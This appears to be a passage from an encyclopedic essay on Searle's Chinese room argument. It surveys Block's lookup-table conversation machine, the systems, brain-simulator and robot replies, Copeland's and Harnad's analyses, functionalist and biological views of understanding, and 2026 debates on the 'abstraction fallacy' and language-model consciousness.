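When N reaches 0, the program stops, and A contains the answer. A child who knows the multiplication tables also gets 28, but by recalling it instead of adding. The child and the program agree on all 144 products in the tables from 1 to 12, so nobody could tell from these answers alone which produced them. But the program can also multiply 13 by 13, which a child who knows only the tables cannot do.

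If a program's replies match a Chinese speaker's, the two compute the same function over those conversations, but they might do so by processes as different as remembering a sum and working it out. Matching replies therefore don't settle whether the program understands Chinese. Uncomputable replies from the speaker wouldn't settle it either. No program could then match that speaker exactly, but people who understand Chinese don't match one another exactly, so a program might understand the language without matching any speaker exactly.

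### Block's conversation machine

A machine can also answer questions by looking up the answers in a table. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes such a machine that would pass a Turing test of any fixed length. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had raised the possibility in 1956, but Block worked it out in detail.

Suppose the test lasts an hour. The judge can press only so many keys in that time, so there are only finitely many things the judge could type. The programmers write one sensible reply to every possible opening remark, then one reply to everything the judge might type next, and so on until the hour is up. To keep the replies consistent, they imagine a particular person answering, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has brought her to a teletype to answer silly questions. During the test, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored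 reply.

Nobody could build Block's machine. At five keystrokes a second on a keyboard with fifty keys, an hour of typing could produce any of about 50<sup>18,000</sup> sequences, a number with more than 30,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. But Block needs the machine only to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. He thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

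Block denies that the machine is intelligent because a programmer thought of every clever remark it prints, as a reply to exactly that conversation. He compares it to someone who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He does not require the machine to work as we do, since he would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked on quite different principles. One might object that programmers are responsible for whatever any machine does. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would show its own intelligence, even if people had supplied the methods, just as our intelligence is ours although our parents helped to produce it.

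*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, reveals that it lacks intelligence. A judge could notice that the machine knows no news from after it was programmed and has nothing to say once the hour is over. Block answers that Robinson Crusoe knew no recent news either, and that a longer test only requires a bigger store. A critic who wants behaviour to decide the matter therefore has to appeal to a conversation of unlimited length, though no real conversation is unlimited.

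Block's machine shows that giving the right answers does not guarantee understanding. Most of Searle's opponents can accept this, since they think that understanding comes from the right *process*, and looking up stored replies is plainly the wrong one. Searle wants a stronger conclusion, that no formal principles are sufficient for understanding, and he needs the Chinese room to argue for it. He says explicitly that his point is not that machines with the same inputs and outputs can work on different principles.

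### The systems reply

In the room, Searle follows the program's rules by hand and answers in Chinese without understanding a word. The most common response, the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese even though Searle doesn't. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and even work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system but still not know which character means "hamburger". Since there is nothing in the system that is not in him, Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either.

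A defender might say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that they are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He thinks the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and whether this is enough is what is in dispute. He adds that his stomach also takes things in, processes them and gives something out, so by the same reasoning it should understand too. This argument works only against someone who thinks that any processing is enough for understanding. A supporter of strong AI can reply that understanding requires one particular, very complex program, and that stomachs don't run it.

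The philosopher David Cole, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, points out that the people outside might ask in Chinese how tall their correspondent is, or what they had for breakfast. The answers would describe someone whose height, breakfast and opinions differ from Searle's. Cole argues that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to this other person, and not to the man or to the system as a whole. This "virtual mind" reply would explain why the man's ignorance of Chinese is irrelevant. It gives us little reason to believe that the other person exists, though, because a novelist can invent the same kinds of details for a fictional narrator.

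### Copeland's logical objection

Copeland takes no position on whether the system understands Chinese. In "The Chinese Room from a Logical Point of View" (2002), and before that in a paper on Searle's later arguments against neural networks, he objects only that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow. As Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, sets it out, the original argument is:

1. No amount of symbol manipulation enables the clerk to understand Chinese.
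2. Therefore, no amount of symbol manipulation by the clerk enables the system to understand Chinese.

Searle argues that because the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, the system he is part of doesn't either. Copeland compares this with arguing that because Bill the cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, the company he works for has never done so. He agrees with Searle that the systems reply begs the question if it simply asserts that the system understands. He also thinks that Schank's program, Searle's original target, did not understand its stories, but this doesn't make Searle's argument valid.

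The version in which the clerk memorises the rules is valid, but it needs an extra premise, which Copeland calls the "Part-Of" principle, that if a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it. Copeland imagines researchers imprinting a program on a small area of a man's cortex. The program proves theorems of tense logic, the logic of "was" and "will be". Formulas go in and proofs come out through wires, but the man understands none of it. Part of him can therefore prove theorems that he can't. If Searle insisted that the man can prove them without realising it, he would have to allow that the memorising clerk might understand Chinese without realising it.

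Searle could reply that the patch of cortex produces proofs but doesn't understand them, so the example doesn't show that a part can *understand* what the whole person does not. Roger Sperry's experiments on split-brain patients, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, may provide a better, real-life example. They suggest that one brain can have two centres of consciousness. Both show some comprehension of language, but only one, usually in the left hemisphere, controls speech. If so, a patient might sincerely deny knowing something that another part of the same brain knows. This casts doubt on the Part-Of principle, for which Searle offers no argument, though it doesn't make it likely that memorising a rule book would create a second mind.

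Searle might fall back on his premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Churchland and Churchland reply that this premise is almost identical to the conclusion, and they offer a parody. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. In their parody, a critic waves a magnet in a dark room, which according to Maxwell produces such waves. The room stays dark, so the critic declares that electromagnetic forces can't be sufficient for light. But the critic is waving the magnet about 10<sup>15</sup> times too slowly to produce visible light.

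Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Steven Pinker likewise think that the slowness of the Chinese room misleads us. The Churchlands' parody does show that "it doesn't look like light to me" is poor evidence. But Maxwell had a theory predicting that waves of high enough frequency would be visible light, and nobody has a comparable theory of which symbol manipulations would produce understanding. The Churchlands agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese.

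### Simulated neurons, water pipes and a robot

The brain-simulator reply replaces Schank's sort of program with one that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Such a program exists if a Turing machine can simulate the brain to any useful accuracy, as it probably can. Searle finds this an odd reply for supporters of strong AI, who had hoped to understand the mind without studying the brain. He then changes his example so that the man operates a set of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. When Chinese characters arrive, the man looks up which valves to turn, and after all the right "firings" the answers come out at the far end.

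Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If someone objects that the man and the pipes understand it together, Searle replies that the man could in principle imagine the whole network instead. He concludes that the program simulates "the wrong things about the brain", because it reproduces the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Searle could tell us he understood nothing in the original room, but nobody can tell us what it is like to be a set of pipes. He therefore has to rely on our feeling that plumbing doesn't understand. Gottfried Leibniz had a similar intuition in the eighteenth century, when he imagined walking into a thinking machine as large as a mill and seeing only parts that push one another. But this intuition is a poor guide, because a visitor to an equally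 enlarged brain would see only cells and chemicals, and brains do understand.

Searle also imagined a gymnasium full of people who play the parts of neurons, none of whom understands Chinese. Churchland and Churchland answer that "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does". They also calculate that using one person for each neuron and a child for each synapse would take 10<sup>14</sup> people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. The Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich had published a smaller version in 1961. In his story, 1,400 students in a stadium spend four hours doing simple sums with binary numbers and passing on the results. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Mickevich's hero reaches the same conclusion as Searle, but one could just as easily conclude that a group can translate a sentence that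 none of its members could.

Supporters of the robot reply grant that a program shut up in a room can't know what a hamburger is. They propose to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections with real hamburgers. Searle answers by imagining the man inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more meaningless symbols, and some of the symbols he hands back move the robot's arms without his knowing it. Jerry Fodor objected that even if a man passing symbols along is the wrong kind of connection with the world, another kind might be right. But as Searle points out, anyone who relies on the robot reply has conceded that symbol manipulation alone is not enough for understanding, and has therefore given up strong AI.

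### What Harnad takes the argument to show

Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's 1980 paper, at first thought little of its argument. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, Harnad (2001) defends the argument, but directs it at a narrower view than Searle did. On that view, mental states are nothing but the running of the right program, and it makes no difference what hardware runs it.

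If mental states are purely computational, everything that runs a given program has the same mental states, including a person who has memorised it. We normally cannot check directly whether another being has a mind, because we cannot become that being. But if computationalism is true, we can get into the same computational state and check whether we have the understanding. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope". Searle imagines running a program for Chinese in this way and concludes that he would not understand the language.

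Searle's argument works only if one person can be the entire system. A person can't, by following rules, become a system that combines a program with something that is not computation, such as sense organs that respond to light, so the argument doesn't rule out understanding in such a system. Harnad therefore concludes that cognition can't *all* be computation, though some of it may be. He thinks Searle went too far in concluding that we should study the brain instead, because machines that combine programs with other processes are still possible.

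Harnad recognizes that the argument assumes understanding is conscious, since the man can report only what he is conscious of. He defends the assumption by arguing that exchanging letters for a lifetime without knowing what any of them meant would be more like sleepwalking than understanding a language. He rejects the idea of a second mind in the man's head as ad hoc speculation, but admits that because it is possible, the argument is not a proof.

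Harnad's version of the argument is better than Searle's because it makes the role of hardware independence clear. Copeland's objection still applies, because the periscope shows what the man is conscious of, and the disputed understanding might belong to something he is only part of. Harnad has a strong case if we find that idea incredible, but he hasn't shown that it is false.

### What a simulation shares with its target

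Whether a simulation has a property of the thing it simulates depends on what that property consists in. Searle points out that a simulated storm doesn't leave anyone wet. But a simulated calculation is a calculation. A computer simulating an abacus arrives at the same total as the abacus, and a simulated chess player's moves can win a real game.

| Target | What an accurate simulation shares with it | What the simulation lacks |
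|---|---|---|
| Storm | The pattern of changes in pressure and wind | Rain |
| Photosynthesis | The order of the reactions | Sugar |
| Abacus | The steps and the total | Beads |
| Chess player | The moves, legal and effective | A hand to move the pieces |
| Chinese speaker | The replies, and perhaps the organisation of the brain | Understanding, according to Searle |

Chalmers's idea of an organisational invariant explains most of the table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a simulation of something is the real thing if being that thing is such an invariant. Being a storm depends on water and air, but being a correct addition does not depend on beads. The encyclopedia also discusses whether an artificial heart is a simulation of a heart or a heart made of different materials. Most people would say it is a heart, since it pumps blood. A computer program that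 simulates a heart pumps nothing, so it is not a heart. Similarly, Churchland and Churchland note that Carver Mead's artificial retina is a chip that responds to real light, not a program that calculates what a retina would do.

Searle would dispute the abacus row, since he says that his adding machine can calculate but has no idea what its numerals mean. The philosopher Fred Dretske likewise thought that adding machines don't literally add, and that *we* add by using them. This is a fair point about adding machines, but the comparison with storms still fails. The simulated storm lacks something the real storm had, whereas the simulated abacus lacks nothing relevant, because the abacus never knew what its beads meant. A person who adds does know what the numerals mean, and the remark about the storm can't settle whether a simulation of that person would know it too, which is the question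 we started with.

Copeland argues that Searle is inconsistent. Searle rightly rejects inferences of the form "X simulates Y, and Y can do something, so X can do it". But to show that neural networks cannot understand Chinese, he argues that the man in the room can simulate any such network without understanding Chinese, so the network doesn't understand it either. If this were valid, anything that simulated a network that understood Chinese would also understand Chinese, which is the kind of inference that Searle rejects.

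### The functionalist and the biological answer

Block distinguishes structural kinds from functional kinds, and whether running the right program produces understanding may depend on which kind understanding is. Water is a structural kind, because a liquid that is not H<sub>2</sub>O is not water, however much it looks like water. A mousetrap is a functional kind, because anything that does the job of catching mice counts as one. Genes are a functional kind too, and if there are Martians, their genes need not consist of DNA. Block has no doubt that intelligence is functional in this sense.

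Functionalists say the same of understanding. On their view, someone understands the word "hamburger" if they are in a state with the right causes and effects. That state makes them expect meat and a bun, infer that the man who stormed out didn't eat his, and perhaps ask for one when they are hungry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two families of theories about how such a state gets its meaning, neither of which requires neurons. On internalist theories, a state means "kiwi" because of its links to other states, such as those for "bird" and "flightless". On externalist theories, it means "kiwi" because it has the right causal connections with actual kiwis.

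Functionalists also deny that a running computer is "syntax alone". Chalmers parodies Searle's argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. A recipe on paper is not crumbly, but following it can produce a cake that is. The parody is effective against premise 3 of Searle's argument if we apply that premise directly to running machines. It does not show that any program produces understanding when run.

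Searle holds that understanding is a biological phenomenon, as likely to depend on its particular biochemistry as lactation or photosynthesis. He therefore sees no more reason to expect understanding from a computer simulation than milk from a simulation of lactation. He also argues that a belief is defined by what it is about rather than by its form, since the belief that it is raining can be expressed in many different sentences. He thinks his opponents are dualists without knowing it, because they treat the mind as something separable from the brain that could run on other hardware. A functionalist needn't accept this description, because mousetraps can be made of wood or steel and are still entirely physical.

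Each side's examples suit its own answer, since calculations don't produce substances like milk and sugar, and we define tools like mousetraps by what they do. Evidence from the brain does not yet show which view is right. Some work on anaesthesia suggests that people lose consciousness when information stops flowing between areas of the cortex, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as the kind of result that would favour functionalism. But anaesthetics are chemicals that change the brain's biology as well as the flow of information.

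The encyclopedia also raises a puzzle about evolution. If a machine could do everything we do without understanding anything, understanding would give an animal no advantage, and it is hard to see why it evolved. Searle has a reasonable answer. Haemoglobin is useful to us because it carries oxygen in our blood, even though octopuses use a different protein to do the same job. In the same way, understanding might be how our brains produce intelligent behaviour, even if a machine could produce it by other means.

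Some of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. If understanding Chinese includes a conscious experience of what the words mean, as Searle later held, functionalists have to show that a program could produce conscious experience, and they need something like Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one at a time. If it consists only of the ability to use words and relate them to one another and to the world, their task is much easier. Someone could then hold that a program understands Chinese without being conscious.

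### Two inferences that fail

Supporters of strong AI sometimes infer that a program understands because it succeeds at its task. Searle infers that no program is enough to produce understanding because the clerk in his Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. Neither inference is valid as it stands.

| | "It runs the program, so it understands" | "The clerk does not understand, so no program does" |
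|---|---|---|
| Premise | The machine runs a program that gives all the answers a Chinese speaker would give | The clerk runs the program and does not understand Chinese |
| Conclusion | The machine understands Chinese | Nothing understands Chinese just by running a program |
| Case that shows the gap | Block's conversation machine, which gives sensible answers without intelligence | Bill the cleaner, who has never sold pyjamas to Korea although his company may have |
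| Premise that would close the gap | Understanding depends only on a system's organisation, and the program reproduces that organisation | If the clerk does not understand, then nothing that his work produces understands either |

Refuting one of these arguments does not support the conclusion of the other. If the clerk's ignorance fails to show that the system understands nothing, that failure gives us no reason to think the system understands something. Searle's task is easier in one respect, because a single exception would refute strong AI, whereas his opponents need a general principle.

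### The abstraction fallacy

In 2026 Alexander Lerchner argued that computational functionalists commit the "abstraction fallacy" by treating an abstract computational description as an intrinsic physical process. He holds that computation depends on a "mapmaker" who decides which physical states count as which symbols. He argues that a mapmaker can't be the product of the map, so symbol manipulation alone can't produce consciousness.

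Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, trace these ideas back to Searle, among others, and compare his answer to the robot reply with what Lerchner calls the "transduction fallacy". A robot's sensors turn light and pressure into voltages, and a converter turns the voltages into digits. The program works on the digits, and motors turn the results into movement. Lerchner argues that giving the program a body does not give it experiences, since it still deals only with digits. Like Searle, he allows that a non-biological machine with the right physical dynamics could be conscious. Bishop and Nasuto think consciousness depends on dynamics grounded in metabolism.

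The argument about transduction seems to rule out human sight too. The retina turns light into electrical signals, and the rest of the visual system never receives the light itself, yet we see. A defender of Lerchner could answer that an engineer calibrates the robot's converter, while nobody calibrates a retina. But then the argument depends on where the calibration came from. Dretske thought that states acquire genuine content through natural selection or learning, and a machine that learned for itself might acquire it too.

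Functionalists can deny that they confuse a description with the thing described. They think the causal process in the running machine produces the mind, and that the program only describes this process. Bishop and Nasuto consider "mechanistic" accounts of computation, such as Piccinini's, an advance but not a solution. They argue that somebody still has to choose which states to distinguish, where the system ends and how to map its states onto a computation, and that the physical facts don't settle these choices.

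This argument is not enough, because biologists make similar choices. Somebody has to decide where the heart ends and the arteries begin, and which movements count as one beat, but the heart pumps blood whatever they decide. The same is true of metabolism, on which Bishop and Nasuto base their account. To show that computing depends on an observer in some stronger sense, they need an argument like Searle's that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. Chalmers's account of causal structure is a serious reply to that argument.

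Chandaria and colleagues think much of the disagreement is about which level of description matters for consciousness. The level might be a system's behaviour, its computations, the causal structure of its hardware, the organism as a whole, or the organism together with its surroundings. They built a statistical model that combines a person's confidence in each level with evidence about a system. For current language models, its estimates of the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They stress that this range shows how sensitive the result is to the assumptions, and is not a measurement. The estimates varied as much with the confidence assigned to each level as with how they read the evidence, so two people who agreed about everything a language model does could still disagree widely about whether it is conscious.
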